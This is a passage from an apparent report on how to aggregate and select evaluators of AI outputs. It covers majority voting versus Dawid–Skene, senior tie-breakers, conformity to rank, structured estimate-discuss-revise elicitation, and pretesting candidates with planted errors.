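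The method works well if most evaluators are right most of the time and make different mistakes. If most of them share a mistake, it becomes the provisional answer and the calculation then confirms it. Suppose five evaluators judge 100 outputs. On ten outputs, four evaluators accept a plausible invented reference and the fifth correctly flags it. All five are right about the other 90. The method would rate the four at 100% and the fifth at 90%, when the true figures are 90% and 100%. Collecting more outputs of the same kind would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

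In Kohli's tests on one dataset, the Dawid–Skene method was right 70.7% of the time, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote. Kohli attributes the lower score to the models' shared mistakes. On another dataset, Dawid–Skene did slightly better than the majority vote, at 89.5% against 88.7%.

Newer methods are meant to model the shared mistakes. *JABER* (2026) describes one, called CARE, that separates the quality of an output from other factors that influence many AI judges at once, such as the length of an answer. But a calculation based only on the votes cannot distinguish a shared mistake from a shared insight without a further assumption. Hossain and colleagues therefore recommend checking a small set of examples with trusted answers before choosing a voting rule. On eight datasets about factual accuracy, their procedure selected the simple majority vote every time.

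### Tie-breakers and lost objections

Many programmes ask two people to judge each output and bring in a third only if they disagree. Suppose two juniors are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes. They disagree on 42% of outputs. If a third junior settles these cases, the final verdicts are right 78.4% of the time. If a senior who is right 80% of the time settles them, the final verdicts are right 82.6% of the time. That is more accurate than having the senior judge every output alone, and it takes less than half as much of the senior's time.

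The calculation may overstate the senior's accuracy. Outputs that divide two juniors are probably harder than average, so the senior may be right less than 80% of the time on them. A programme therefore has to compare seniors with other candidates on disputed outputs rather than ordinary ones.

Adjudication also misses every mistake that the two juniors share. Even if their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 9% of outputs, and the senior never sees these. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.3, both are wrong on about 15%. Sending the senior a random sample of the agreed verdicts would show how common such mistakes are.

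There is little direct evidence on whether senior tie-breakers beat majority votes in AI evaluation. Among Kohli's AI judges, the best single model beat the majority vote by 2.5 to 6.5 points on three of four datasets and roughly tied with it on the fourth. But Kohli identified the best model from its results on the same items. In the workshops run by Burgman and colleagues, the highest-status person had no such advantage over the group's average. Together, these results support giving the final decision to someone with a good test record, but offer little support for choosing that person by rank.

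An adjudicator from a neighbouring field can overrule a junior evaluator who is right, much as some mathematicians in *IMProofBench* rejected sound proofs. Requiring the adjudicator to respond in writing to the junior's specific reason might prevent some of these mistakes.

Juniors can also give up a correct objection before anyone counts the votes. In the four-person panel, the three juniors contribute only when all of them contradict the senior. This happens on 9% of outputs, and the juniors are then right 76% of the time. If each junior who disagrees gives in to the senior with probability h, then

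panel accuracy = 0.80 + 0.047 × (1 − h)³

The benefit of having juniors falls from 4.7 points to 2.4 if each gives in 20% of the time, and to 0.6 if each gives in 50% of the time. The programme would still be paying for four opinions, and the agreement in its records would look reassuring.

It is unclear how often this happens among AI evaluators. The Microsoft engineers rated identical code slightly higher when it carried a principal engineer's name, so rank can influence a judgement even when nobody senior is present. However, the student reviewers at the machine learning conference joined more of the discussions than the regular reviewers did, though their pretest and mentoring may have made it easier to disagree.

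### Estimate, discuss, revise

Structured elicitation is designed to keep the benefits of discussion without the pressure to agree. In the version Hemming and colleagues used to collect predictions about the Great Barrier Reef, people first answered every question privately. The organisers then randomly sorted them into eight groups and showed each group its members' answers without names. For ten days, group members emailed comments to a facilitator, who passed them on and asked people with unusually high or low answers to explain their reasoning. Finally, everyone privately submitted revised answers, and the organisers averaged them, so nobody had to reach a consensus.

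Of the 58 people who stayed to the end, 44 changed at least one of their best guesses, and 36 of those 44 became more accurate overall. They changed only a few answers each, and typically about two thirds of the changes were improvements. Some of the gains came from clearing up misunderstandings. One participant had predicted 60 crown-of-thorns starfish per two-minute survey, realised the mistake during the discussion, and changed the prediction to 0.6, much closer to the true figure of 0.14.

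The study had no group that revised its answers without discussion, so a second look alone might have produced part of the improvement. The researchers saw little sign that people just followed the group, and most participants were reluctant to change their answers. But discussion doesn't always help. When the AI safety researchers in *TASTE* discussed their scores in pairs, their agreement with colleagues outside the pair didn't increase.

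Averaging was useful on its own. After the discussion, six of the eight groups were more accurate than three quarters of the individuals. Each group then had only five to nine members, yet averaging all 58 people did no better than a typical group. Shared mistakes would produce this result because they limit how much each additional person adds.

Each evaluator would first record a verdict on the AI output, the location of any flaw and why they flagged it. A facilitator would circulate the reasons without names or ranks, and everyone would then submit a final verdict privately. Comparing the first and final verdicts on outputs with a known answer would show whether sharing reasons corrects more mistakes than it causes. If it doesn't, the programme can skip that step and count the first verdicts.

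### A selection procedure

The first step is to pretest candidates on the kind of output they will check. Half of the items should contain planted errors and half should be sound, because the fingerprint novices would have looked almost as good as the examiners if tested only on matching pairs. Robson and colleagues also advise using as many items as practical and recording "can't tell" separately from a forced choice. Candidates should get the same items, or random selections from one large pool, so that nobody passes just by getting an easy set.

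A test of about 40 items is enough for a first selection. With a pass mark of 28, 96% of candidates who are right 80% of the time pass, compared with about 1% of those who guess. Somewhat more than half of those who are right 70% of the time also pass, so the scores shouldn't be used to rank the people selected. Testing can also admit good evaluators who lack the usual experience, as it did with the conference's student reviewers. A licence or doctorate may still be legally necessary, but it doesn't replace the test.

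Evaluators should record a first judgement before they see anyone else's, whether from a senior colleague or an AI. To check an AI's diagnosis of a scan, for example, they can look at the scan and write down their own diagnosis before opening the AI's. The evidence that this order improves accuracy is mixed, as the experiment with skin photographs showed, but with first judgements on record the programme can also see who changed their mind and in which direction. Working independently through a long proof or report may take too long, so the programme could ask for independent answers on a random sample.

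The programme should record flags separately from the overall verdict or score. The ratings in *EduPanel*, for example, would have hidden most of the planted errors that the experts noticed. A majority vote can also discard a flag that only one person had the knowledge to raise. The programme should therefore check the specific claim behind each flag, such as by looking up the reference or running the code. To keep the number of checks manageable, it can start with the most serious suspected flaws and with flags from people whose earlier flags have usually been right.

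New evaluators should start with equal votes, since a short pretest can't justify finer weights. If a programme then slips five outputs with known answers into each person's work every week, it will have 260 results per person after a year, close to the 290 needed to tell 80% accuracy from 70%. It can use these results in shrunken weights from the first week. The results also give people the feedback they need to improve, and can reveal a slow decline like the one among the medical journal's reviewers.

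Seniors are most useful for outputs that require domain knowledge. A programme that checks company emissions figures, for example, could have juniors look for wrong digits and send questions about the accounting rules to specialists of any rank. It should test this split by planting errors of both kinds and comparing how many of each the two groups catch, because seniors may be better at finding both, as the senior radiologists were.
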